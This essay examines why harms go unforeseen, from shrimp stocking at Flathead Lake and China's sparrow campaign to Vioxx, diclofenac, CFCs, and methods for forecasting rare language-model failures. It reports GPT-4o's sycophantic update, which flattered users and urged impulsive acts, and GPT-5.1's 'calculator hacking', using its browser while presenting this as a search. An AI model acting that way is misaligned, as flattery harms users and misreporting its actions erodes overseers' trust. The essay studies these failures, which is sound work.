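
Fisheries managers in Montana wanted to provide more food for kokanee, a salmon that lives in lakes. Between 1968 and 1975 they put opossum shrimp into several lakes upstream of Flathead Lake. The shrimp drifted downstream and appeared in Flathead in 1981. *Shrimp Stocking, Salmon Collapse, and Eagle Displacement* (Spencer, McClelland and Stanford, 1991) describes what followed.

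Kokanee salmon hunt by sight near the surface during the day. The shrimp spend the day on the bottom and rise at night, so the salmon rarely met them. When the shrimp rose, they ate the tiny water fleas that the salmon depended on. In the early 1980s, as many as 118,000 kokanee had spawned in one year in McDonald Creek, in Glacier National Park. Observers counted 330 in 1987 and 50 in 1989. Bald eagles had gathered there each autumn to eat the salmon, and the highest daily count of eagles fell from 639 in 1981 to 25 in 1989.

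Predation also made matters worse. Ellis, Stanford and colleagues (2011) found in *Long-term effects of a trophic cascade in a large lake ecosystem* that lake trout, which people had introduced decades earlier, multiplied once their young could feed on shrimp in deep water. The adult trout ate kokanee.

The managers were copying a success in Kootenay Lake, British Columbia, where kokanee salmon in one arm had grown unusually large after people added shrimp. Researchers later explained that the salmon could catch the shrimp in daylight because currents carried the shrimp into that arm over a shallow ledge, which Flathead does not have.

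Biologists had described the shrimp's nightly migration by 1960, so a careful reasoner could have noticed that the shrimp and salmon would seldom meet and might compete. Lake Tahoe provided a direct warning, since its water fleas had nearly vanished after managers added shrimp in the 1960s, but researchers published that finding in 1975, too late for most of the Montana releases. The failure to foresee the harm to the salmon was therefore mainly a failure of reasoning. Predicting the rise of lake trout would probably have required better measurements of what limited their young, although a predictor that listed everything in the lake that could eat shrimp would have had a reason to seek those measurements.

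### China's sparrow campaign

In 1958 the Chinese government told people to kill sparrows, along with rats, flies and mosquitoes, because sparrows eat grain. People destroyed nests and banged pots to keep the birds in the air until they fell from exhaustion. But sparrows also eat crop-damaging insects and feed them to their young. Killing sparrows therefore saved some grain from the birds but lost some to insects, and the net effect depended on which amount was larger.

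Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Campaigning for Extinction*, compared harvests in counties with more and less suitable habitat for sparrows, before and after the campaign to kill them. An increase of one standard deviation in suitability was associated with a further fall of 5.3 percent in rice harvests and 8.7 percent in wheat harvests. They attribute about a fifth of the national crop loss during the famine of 1959 to 1961, and nearly two million deaths, to killing the sparrows. State grain collection made the effect deadlier by taking food from counties whose harvests had failed.

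China's Great Famine killed tens of millions of people by most estimates, and policies other than killing sparrows caused most of the deaths. The estimate of deaths caused by killing sparrows assumes that those other policies did not, for unrelated reasons, do more harm in areas with many sparrows. It is more certain that killing sparrows raised the death toll than how much it did so.

Scientists had warned the government. The ornithologist Zheng Zuoxin had studied what sparrows ate and argued for controlling them where they damaged crops instead of exterminating them. In 1960 the government replaced sparrows with bedbugs on its list of pests. By the missing-knowledge test, this was the clearest failure of reasoning of the three, since both paths were known and the stakes were enormous. Officials needed measurements to calculate the net loss, but they could have gathered them by trying the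 policy in one province for a season. A better predictor would have helped only if the government had acted on its predictions.

### How often biological control causes harm

These three cases, like the famous failures in physics and engineering, can't show how often such plans go wrong. Biological control, which means releasing a living enemy of a pest to suppress it, offers a fairer sample because researchers have surveyed hundreds of releases, including uneventful ones.

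*What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* (Suckling and Sforza, 2014) reviews 512 species released against weeds and finds that more than 99 percent had no known significant harmful effect on other plants. The largest harms came from a moth that attacks native cacti and a weevil that attacks native thistles. The true rate of harm may be higher, because nobody has monitored every native plant, but Suckling and Sforza argue that a major decline would probably have attracted attention.

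Insects released to control other insects have a less reassuring record. Hawkins and Marino (1997) looked at 313 species of parasitic insect introduced to North America and found reports of 51 of them, or 16 percent, attacking native insects. Few researchers had checked whether these attacks reduced native populations. Some of the worst releases fall outside both surveys, including Australia's 1935 release of cane toads to eat beetles in sugar cane. The toads eat almost any small animal and poison many predators that try to eat them.

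Scientists at first mostly tested whether an insect being considered for weed control would eat crops. Before they released the thistle weevil in North America in the late 1960s, tests showed that it could also feed on native thistles. The people who approved it did not consider that a serious objection, so the harm to native thistles came from a judgement about what mattered, and more accurate prediction would not have prevented it. Testing on native relatives of the weed later became routine. Suckling and Sforza say that regulators would not permit either of the two most harmful insects today. This doesn't prove that testing made releases safer, since slow harms from recent releases have had less time to appear.

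There is good evidence that such tests measure something useful. *Predictable risk to native plants in weed biological control* (Pemberton, 2000) examined 117 species established to control weeds in the United States and the Caribbean. Fifteen of them used native plants, 41 kinds in total. Thirty-six of those plants belonged to the same genus as the target weed, and four more belonged to closely related genera. Only one of the 117 species used an unrelated native plant. Scientists could therefore have predicted nearly all the direct risk from how closely the native plants were related to the target weeds, without modelling a food web.

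Testing which plants an insect eats does not show which animals will feed on it. In the 1970s, scientists released two species of gall fly in North America to control spotted knapweed. The flies kept to their target but did not control it, and their larvae became abundant winter food for deer mice. *Biological control agents elevate hantavirus by subsidizing deer mouse populations* (Pearson and Callaway, 2006) reports over three times as many mice that tested positive for hantavirus where this food was available. Hantavirus can kill people. As with the vultures poisoned by a cattle drug in South Asia, the harm reached a species that nobody had tested.

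People have thus learned to foresee direct harm well, because they could repeat a cheap test in quarantine and compare its results with what happened after release. They have far fewer examples of indirect harm to learn from, and each may take decades to appear. A predictor could still use these records to estimate ξ, the chance that an action will produce something its models cannot explain. It would assign a much higher ξ to releasing a toad that eats almost anything than to releasing a fly that feeds on one weed. It would also assign a higher ξ to a fly that becomes abundant without controlling its weed than to one that destroys its own food supply. The Montana managers also had a record to learn from, but they relied on a success at Kootenay Lake, where the shrimp had helped the salmon for a reason nobody yet understood.

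## Harms that appear only at large scale or after years

The record of biological control covers a few hundred releases, so it probably does not include a harm that follows one release in ten thousand. Any test on a small number of cases has the same weakness. If the chance of harm in each trial is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Thus n trials without harm are good evidence only that the chance of harm is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The same rule applies to a run of sound safety arguments.

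If 3,000 people take a drug in a trial and none suffers a certain harm, the rate of that harm could still be as high as one in a thousand. At that rate, ten million users would include 10,000 cases. If the rate were one in 10,000, the trial would have a 74 percent chance of finding no cases, and ten million users would include 1,000. A more intelligent predictor cannot reduce the upper limit using the same 3,000 results alone, although other knowledge can help, such as experience with a chemically similar drug.

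### Estimating what remains unseen

The rule of three applies to a harm that somebody has already named. Statisticians can also estimate how likely the next observation is to be of a kind that nobody has seen. The Good–Turing estimate of that chance is Φ₁/n, where Φ₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in n observations. It works because an observation picked at random from the n is new compared with the rest only if its kind occurs once, which is true of Φ₁ of them.

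For example, if a company has 10,000 reports of faults in a product, and 50 of them each describe a fault that appears in no other report, the next report has about a 0.5 percent chance of describing a new fault. For an action that people repeat many times, the same calculation can estimate ξ, the chance of something an agent's models cannot explain. The estimate does not show what the new fault will be or how much damage it will do.

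Good and Toulmin extended the estimate in 1956 to new samples of any size. If the new sample is t times as large as the old one, the expected number of new kinds is

Φ₁t − Φ₂t² + Φ₃t³ − …,

where Φᵢ is the number of kinds seen i times. The classic example, which Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, recount, comes from a naturalist named Corbet, who spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. Another two years of trapping would make t = 1, and the formula gives 118 − 74 + 44 − … = 75 new species. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) proves that the formula is close to the best possible when the new sample is no larger than the old one.

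For four more years, t = 2 and the formula breaks down. Corbet caught six species 15 times each, and their term alone is 6 × 2¹⁵ = 196,608, so small chance differences in how often he caught the common species swamp the estimate. Orlitsky and colleagues found a smoothed version that works for larger t, and proved that no method can do much better in the worst case. The smoothed estimate stays accurate only while t is below some multiple of log n, where n is the sample size. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14 and that of a trillion about 28, so increasing the sample from a million to a trillion only doubles the range of t. If a product's makers test it a million times and customers use it a billion times, t = 1,000, which is far outside this range.

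The proof covers every possible method, so a superhuman predictor that had only the counts would face the same limit. It could do better only if it knew something else about the unseen kinds, such as how they arise.

### Numbers, accumulation and thresholds

These estimates assume that later cases resemble the tested ones and do not affect one another. If so, the total harm is proportional to the number of users, and a larger trial would reveal it.

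Some harms instead build up over time. Suppose that a pollutant enters the air at a constant rate E and that each molecule lasts τ years on average. After t years the amount in the air is

Eτ(1 − e^(−t/τ)).

If τ is 100 years, only about 1 percent of the eventual amount is present after one year, so a one-year study will find little, no matter how many places it covers.

Other harms begin only past a threshold, as flutter in a bridge begins only above a certain wind speed. A million trials below the threshold will all go well, and by the rule of three the estimated risk will be below three in a million, but that estimate doesn't apply above the threshold. A substance that accumulates can also push a system past a threshold years after testing ends.

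### Vioxx

Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) from May 1999 to September 2004, and over 80 million people took it. In a trial of 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, serious damage to the stomach and gut was about half as common with Vioxx as with naproxen, an older drug, but heart attacks were more common. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* notes that the trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. The researchers who ran the trial suggested that naproxen had protected the heart, as aspirin does.

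That explanation required naproxen to prevent a much larger share of heart attacks than aspirin does. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports a fivefold difference in heart attacks between Vioxx and naproxen. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, report a 2.4-fold difference. To account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80 percent of heart attacks by the first estimate and 58 percent by the second. Researchers raised concerns in print in 2001, and again in 2002 using unpublished data. A placebo-controlled trial of 2,586 patients settled the question in 2004, recording 46 vascular events with Vioxx and 26 with placebo. Merck withdrew the drug because of that result.

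Wide use had meanwhile produced far more cases, but few doctors had reason to connect them with Vioxx. Heart attacks are common among the elderly people who take painkillers, so an extra one does not look like a side effect. Moslemzadeh and colleagues studied how early British medical records could have revealed the danger. They compared each patient's use of Vioxx in the three months before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use in earlier periods. The link was detectable two years after the drug's launch. However, they knew which drug and illnesses to examine. A system watching every drug for every illness would also raise many false alarms.

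The total harm from Vioxx is uncertain. Moslemzadeh and colleagues multiply 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 trial patients by 80 million users to get a possible 1.3 million cases worldwide. This estimate is probably too high, because many people took Vioxx only briefly, and the researchers' own data show a clear increase in risk only after three months of continuous use. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites an estimate of up to 120,000 cardiovascular events in the United States, 40,000 to 60,000 of them fatal.

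By the missing-knowledge test, better reasoning would have been enough in 2000 to suspect that Vioxx was dangerous, but confirming the risk required a new trial. A predictor would also have depended on what Merck disclosed. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that the published account of another Merck trial left out some participants' deaths.

### Diclofenac

Diclofenac relieves pain and inflammation in cattle without harming them. After its patent expired, cheap versions came into wide use on Indian farms. Vultures that ate the carcasses of treated animals died of kidney failure. 4Vultures' *The social costs of Vulture Collapse in India* reports that India's vulture population fell by more than 95 percent. Researchers identified the cause only in 2004.

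A small risk at each meal can nearly wipe out a population over several years. Suppose, using invented figures, that one carcass in 200 carries a lethal dose and that a vulture feeds on 120 carcasses a year. Its chance of surviving the year is 0.995¹²⁰, or about 55 percent. If hardly any young birds replace the dead, 95 percent of the population will be gone in five years.

India's vultures used to eat dead livestock before it could rot or feed other animals. Frank and Sudarshan (2024), in *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*, estimate that the loss of these vultures raised human deaths in affected districts by at least 4.2 percent between 2000 and 2005, according to a summary of the same title by EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago. The loss may have caused half a million deaths in total (The Week, *How loss of India's vultures might have led to half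 a million deaths*). The estimate assumes that nothing else raised death rates more in districts that had suited vultures over the same period. Other changes fit the proposed cause, since the number of dogs grew in those districts, sales of rabies vaccine rose sharply, and water quality declined.

People already knew that vultures ate dead cattle, so a careful reasoner could have predicted that they would swallow the drug given to cattle. Learning that it would kill them required a new test, but feeding treated meat to a few captive birds would have been enough. It was hard to pick that test from all the possible ones because insects, dogs, fish and soil bacteria also come into contact with cattle or their remains.

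### CFCs and the ozone hole

Early refrigerators used ammonia or sulphur dioxide, which are poisonous. In 1930 the chemist Thomas Midgley demonstrated a replacement, one of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), by inhaling it and blowing out a candle with it. The gas was neither toxic nor flammable, so it met the safety requirements that mattered for a kitchen.

Its stability caused the harm. Nothing near the ground breaks CFCs down, so they accumulate, and some last about a century. In the early 1970s James Lovelock detected them in air far from any factory. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland then asked what would eventually destroy them, and in 1974 they answered that ultraviolet light in the stratosphere would split the molecules and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that shields the Earth from much of that light, in two steps:

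Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

A chlorine atom released from a CFC destroys ozone without being used up, so it can repeat the cycle tens of thousands of times. The prediction that CFCs would deplete ozone was good enough to act on, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. By the early 1980s, models predicted that the world would lose less than 10 percent of its ozone over about a century.

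In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their Antarctic station had already fallen by about a third. A NASA satellite had recorded the low values too, but its software had flagged them as possible errors. The models included only reactions between gases. In those reactions most of the chlorine ends up in hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), which do not attack ozone. On the ice particles of clouds that form in the stratosphere below about −78 °C, the two react with each other:

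HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃.

Chlorine gas builds up through the dark Antarctic winter, and the first spring sunlight splits it into atoms that destroy ozone within weeks.

The missing-knowledge test gives a different result at each date. In 1930 nobody could have measured such small traces of CFCs in the air, and chemists did not yet know how chlorine affects the ozone layer. By 1974 scientists could foresee some loss of ozone by reasoning from Lovelock's measurement. To foresee the hole, they also needed to know how fast the reaction runs on ice, which laboratories first published in 1987. Satellites had already observed the clouds, so a better reasoner might have asked laboratories to measure that rate. Extrapolating from ozone records elsewhere in the world would not have helped, because the air there was too warm for the clouds to form.

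### An update that passed its tests

An AI company can expand a model's use from a few thousand testers to hundreds of millions of people in a day. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later.

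OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. Automated tests of behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' approval. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened another training signal that had limited sycophancy.

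A larger trial would not have prevented this mistake, because the behaviour was common and more users would have produced more thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI was measuring whether people liked a reply, but the harm lay in what agreeable replies might do to them over time. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its staff had discussed sycophancy before the launch, so the company failed to measure a danger it already knew about.

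### Forecasting rare replies

Truly rare behaviours need a different approach. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times may comply the next time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to get information from tests in which nothing goes wrong. For each test query they measure p, the probability that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score

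ψ = −ln(−ln p).

Jones and colleagues then sort the queries by score. In the upper tail, the logarithm of the share S of queries that exceed a given score ψ is often close to a straight line, ln S = aψ + b. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to a share of 1/n, which gives the expected score of the worst query among n.

On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln p by a constant. Suppose the constant is 2 and the worst of 1,000 test queries has p = e⁻⁸, or about one in 3,000. The worst of 10,000 should then have p = e⁻⁴, or 2 percent, and the worst of 100,000 should have p = e⁻², or 14 percent. A developer could therefore predict that some query will often succeed before seeing any query succeed.

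The team tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using up to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. For most of these tests, p was the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence, because measuring the probability of any harmful reply would have taken too many samples.

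In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives harmful replies, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. They adjust the model's internal values to make harmful replies more common, then weight each reply by its probability under the normal model divided by its probability under the altered one. A reply that the change makes 100 times as likely counts as a hundredth of a reply. Their ordinary tests also show that testing each request only once can understate the risk. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when tested once, but to 74 percent of them at least once in 10,000 tries. Rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

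Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's internal values, and they tested it only on single replies. Two later methods do not alter the model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, concentrate their samples on partly written replies that seem to be heading towards the rare event. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only prompts and replies. They keep the prompts that produce the most extreme replies, vary them, and repeat. If three rounds each keep the top tenth, and half of the final prompts cross the danger threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.5, or one in 2,000. They used this method to study excessively long replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution, so the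 results do not show how often real users would get such replies.

### When the tail changes shape

A forecast from a straight line through the top ten scores covers only the kinds of query in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can be far too low if real use includes a rare, riskier kind of query that the test lacks. For all eleven models tested with real prompts marked as toxic, Jones and colleagues' method underestimated the highest chance of a reply beginning with an offensive word.

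Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's behaviour on common queries carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecaster can predict the rare behaviour from common queries alone. They therefore train the model to be easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly use a small part of a large set of queries to forecast the worst scores in the whole set, then adjust the model to reduce the error. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60 without making the models riskier. Engineers may therefore be able to make an unpredictable system more predictable, but this training still requires examples of the rare queries.

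### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI forecasts how often a new model will misbehave after release by removing the last reply from past ChatGPT conversations, having the new model write another, and counting the misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes this method. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

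Many behaviours occurred at similar rates in GPT-5.4 and the model before it, so assuming that every rate would stay the same was about as accurate overall as the replay method. The replay method was better at predicting large changes, coming closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A retrospective test also found that replaying conversations would have revealed a new behaviour, "calculator hacking", before release. GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

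Williams and colleagues also seriously underestimated some rates. They forecast that GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional reliance in 10.6 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 32.1. For calculator hacking, they forecast 1.7 and observed 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, and engineers can reduce those differences.

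The method cannot measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. In a service handling a billion messages a day, a behaviour at that rate would occur 5,000 times daily. The tail methods can estimate rarer events, but only for behaviours somebody has already defined. Replaying conversations can reveal a behaviour nobody has defined if it is common enough and an automated auditor recognises it as misbehaviour.

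### Harms outside any single reply

All these methods judge replies one at a time or in short exchanges, so they miss harm that no single reply contains. A person may come to depend on a chatbot over a year of conversations, even if a judge would pass each one. Each dose of diclofenac was likewise safe for the cow that received it. Williams and colleagues replay only one reply per conversation, and found no clear benefit in early attempts to simulate more. Simulating a full conversation would still not show the effects of a year of conversations.

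Testing queries separately also cannot reveal harms that appear only above a certain number of users. Sending one driver down a quiet side street is harmless, but giving ten thousand drivers the same advice at once blocks the street. The probability that a reply is harmful therefore depends on how many other people receive similar replies. A developer could simulate many users together, but would first have to guess which of their interactions matter.

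Past use also cannot show what people will do with abilities that no earlier model had. Jones and colleagues assume that test and real queries come from the same source, but they note that attackers adapt and users find new applications. They also checked their method only on deployments up to a thousand times the size of the test.

Releasing a system gradually and watching for trouble can partly make up for limited foresight if the harm appears quickly and people can reverse it. OpenAI noticed its model's sycophancy within two days and needed about one more day to restore the old model. More than half a century passed between Midgley's demonstration of CFCs and the discovery of the ozone hole, and the chlorine already in the air would keep destroying ozone for decades after production stopped.

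## Whether greater capability shrinks or moves the unforeseeable

A better predictor can foresee more of the consequences of an act. A superhuman predictor with the plans for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge or the shrimp releases above Flathead Lake would probably have found the danger that the experts missed. But greater capability also makes new acts possible. In 1900 nobody was making CFCs in quantity, so nobody could misjudge their effect on the ozone layer. The disagreement is therefore about whether an agent's foresight grows faster than the number and size of the acts it can carry out.

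### A model of reach and foresight

A simple model with invented numbers makes the question exact. Let N be the number of large, novel acts in a year and q the share of them whose consequences the agent seriously misjudges. Then

expected surprises per year = N × q.

With 100 such acts a year and an error rate of 1 percent, there is one surprise a year. If greater capability cuts the error rate to 0.1 percent but raises the number of acts to 10,000, there are ten surprises a year. Surprises become rarer only if the error rate falls by a larger factor than the number of acts rises. Here the acts increased a hundredfold, so the error rate would have to fall below 0.01 percent.

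Surprises may also become more harmful. If s is the average harm from a misjudged act, the expected harm is N × q × s. If each surprise in the example also does ten times as much harm, the expected harm rises a hundredfold. To prevent any increase, the error rate would have to fall to a thousandth of its original value.

An agent's average error rate can rise even as the agent gets better at every kind of act. Suppose an agent misjudges 1 percent of fairly familiar acts and 20 percent of very unfamiliar ones, and that 99 of its 100 acts are fairly familiar. It misjudges about 1.2 of them on average. A more capable agent misjudges only 0.1 percent and 5 percent, but half of its 100 acts are very unfamiliar, so it misjudges about 2.6 on average. Tests on a fixed set of problems would show a large improvement in both categories but would not show the shift toward unfamiliar acts.

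The important number for irreversible harm is the chance that it happens at least once. If one surprise in a thousand is an irreversible disaster, a rate of one surprise a year gives about a 10 percent chance of disaster in a century, and ten a year gives about 63 percent.

### Why reach may grow faster

The sociologist Robert Merton listed five causes of unforeseen results in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). People may lack knowledge. They may reason badly, for instance by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want the intended result so much that they ignore the others, or hold values that require an act whatever its further effects. A public prediction may also change behaviour so that it no longer comes true. Greater capability should reduce the first two causes. It does much less about the third and fourth, which concern what an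 agent attends to. For example, the Chinese officials who ordered the killing of sparrows had an ornithologist's advice available. Self-defeating predictions may become more common as more people act on a predictor's forecasts.

Merton also pointed out that learning takes time and energy, so it is often sensible for people to act on incomplete knowledge. A faster thinker needs less time to learn each fact, but if it acts more often, it has more to check.

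In *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Jonas (1973) argued that predictive knowledge falls behind the technical knowledge that gives people their power, and that recognising one's ignorance therefore becomes a duty. For most of history, he wrote, the good and bad effects of an act were close to it in space and time, and people needed little predictive knowledge to behave well. Modern technology has effects that spread across the planet, last for generations and cannot be reversed. They also add up, so later acts take place under different conditions from those in which people gained their experience.

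He described this gap but did not prove that it must last. People have usually put more effort into making things than into studying their side effects, and a system built for prediction might correct that. His point about accumulation is harder to answer because it applies directly to learned predictors. The more an agent changes the world, the less the world resembles the agent's records of it.

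David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described a related problem in 1980. To avoid a technology's harm, people must know about the harm and be able to change the technology, but they can seldom do both at once. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change is slow and expensive. One reason, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, is that by then some people have an interest in keeping the technology.

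Better foresight would weaken this dilemma by revealing some harms earlier, but faster adoption would strengthen it. If a technology's number of users doubles every month and a harm takes a year to appear, the technology will have 4,096 times as many users by then. If the number doubles every two weeks, it grows more than 16-million-fold in 48 weeks. A predictor that speeds up invention and distribution therefore has to detect harms sooner to leave people the same chance of correcting them.

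Collingridge did not think the position was hopeless. Genus and Stirling list his remedies in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, which include keeping several options open, choosing designs that tolerate error and preferring many small units to a few large ones. They add that knowledge about a whole class of similar decisions may be enough to avoid a big mistake, even when nobody yet knows how the particular technology will behave. The records of biological control provide this kind of knowledge.

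The sociologist Charles Perrow explained in *Normal Accidents* (1984) why some systems surprise even the people who run them. His main example was the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, an indicator light led the operators to think it had closed, and they reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. Perrow argued that such accidents are unavoidable when a system's parts interact in so many ways that small faults combine in ways nobody has listed, and are so tightly coupled that one fault leads to the next before anybody can step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more interactions.

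Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers replied that some organisations run complex and tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. Their best-known case is the US Navy's aircraft carriers, where crews train constantly and even junior sailors can stop a landing. Accidents in such systems are therefore not as inevitable as Perrow claimed. But those crews practise the same operations thousands of times, and people set the pace. When automated systems interact with one another, people no longer have time to intervene. On 6 May 2010, in a market full of trading programs, a leading US share index lost several percent within minutes and regained most of the loss within half an hour. More capable agents could model such interactions better, but they would also have to predict one another's behaviour.

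### Agents that must try everything

An agent can also endanger itself by looking for something better. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent that meets one demanding standard of success cannot avoid this danger, however intelligent it is.

The agent repeatedly chooses an action and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It assumes only that its environment is computable, meaning that a program could calculate the probability of each observation and reward. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected future reward converges to the best obtainable from its current situation. Even an agent that has fallen into a trap meets this standard if no other strategy would do better inside the trap.

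The theorem applies to any event E, such as the agent's own destruction. With probability 1, either E happens or it becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent no longer has repeated, recognisable opportunities to cause E with more than some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it has lost all such opportunities to destroy itself, because anything that can act freely in the real world has many.

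To see why, suppose the agent has pressed a certain button five times and will never press it again. Another possible environment has behaved in exactly the same way so far, but in that one the sixth press brings the maximum reward for ever. The agent's experience is the same in both, so it never presses the button in the second environment either, and it always does worse there than it could. That contradicts the assumption that it becomes optimal in every environment. The agent must therefore keep trying every course of action for as long as the opportunity recurs. If each try has at least a probability ε of setting off a trap, the chance of escaping n tries is at most

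(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For a 1 percent trap, this is 37 percent after 100 tries and about 0.004 percent after 1,000.

The proof assumes that no course of action in the real environment brings nearly maximal reward forever, because an agent that had found such a reward might stop exploring. But all the asymptotically optimal agents that anyone had designed by 2020 try everything anyway, so the result applies to them without the assumption.

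Greater intelligence does not protect an agent, because the danger comes from the standard of success it tries to meet. The agent can adopt a lower standard instead. For example, one of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, although he could not rule out that he was missing a great opportunity.

AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable environment by its probability, can behave in the same way. In a simplified example, one lever always gives a reward of 0.5. A second lever gives nothing until some unknown moment and 1 from then on, but there is a 50 percent chance that it will never give a reward. At the start, one try of the second lever raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the lever will ever give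 a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent goes back to the first lever permanently.

The theorem does not apply to such an agent because the agent leaves some questions unanswered. The region it cannot foresee is as large as before, but the agent stays out of it. Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent that, like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, leaves exploration to a mentor. This newer design asks for help more often when it expects to learn more, but it is only as safe as the mentor's experiments.

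Most research on learning by trial and error assumes that an agent can always get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. A method developed under that assumption may fail badly in a world where some mistakes cannot be undone.

### How foresight could keep up

The most direct way to reduce surprises is to learn more from the same information. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) accepts that prediction has limits but argues that people may be nowhere near them. In a forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped run, superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days away. Most superforecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects, yet they also did better than intelligence analysts who could read classified reports. Human forecasters had evidently left useful information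 unused.

According to the same work, weather forecasters and chess players develop this kind of skill because they face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. The skill fails to develop when people face a different problem each time and may never learn the answer, as intelligence analysts do. Large first-time acts are more like the analysts' problems. A more capable system may need fewer examples, but it still needs some evidence that its way of reasoning works for acts of that kind.

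Simulation can partly replace experience. A simulation of a million identical molecules needs the properties of only one, so it can require far less data than a model that learns the behaviour of the whole gas from past records. It can then predict conditions that nobody has recorded, as physics-based weather models do. A system with enough computing power might simulate cells from their molecules and whole organisms from their cells. But a simulation contains only the mechanisms its builders include. A simulation of Hanford's reactor that omitted xenon-135 would have run without error, and no theory available in 1944 could have supplied the isotope's neutron-absorption cross section.

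An agent can also try an act on a small scale first, if it can undo the trial. This is probably the best general protection, and it requires little foresight. But it works less well when the agent is in a hurry, because a trial must last as long as the harm takes to appear. A system that thinks a thousand times faster than people must still wait for a pollutant to accumulate, and it has a stronger incentive than they do to end the trial early.

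Some actions cannot be usefully tested on a small scale first. A field trial of an organism that spreads by itself is already a release, and a small amount of reflective dust in the stratosphere would not show how the monsoon responds to a large amount. An agent considering such an action has to rely on simulations and on arguments from similar cases, so the risk cannot fall below a minimum set by the chance that those arguments are flawed.

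Safety margins protect against errors of a known kind but unknown size, as the spare fuel channels did at Hanford. They cost money, as the stiffer trusses would have at Tacoma Narrows, so competition tends to reduce them. A predictor that is usually right may make margins look wasteful, because years can pass without anyone needing them.

Finally, an agent can limit itself to acts it understands. In the model, N is partly a choice, because an agent capable of 10,000 novel acts doesn't have to perform them. The usual way to choose is to accept every act whose risk is below a fixed limit, but then the total risk grows with the number of acts. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, and every act the agent performs is just below it. With 100 acts a year, the chance of disaster is about 1 percent a year. If the agent gets better at finding useful acts and performs 10,000 a year,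 the chance is about 63 percent. To keep it at 1 percent, the agent has to lower the limit to 1 in a million. It must also be able to tell a 1 in a million risk from a 1 in 10,000 risk, which by the rule of three would take millions of comparable cases unless it has some other good argument.

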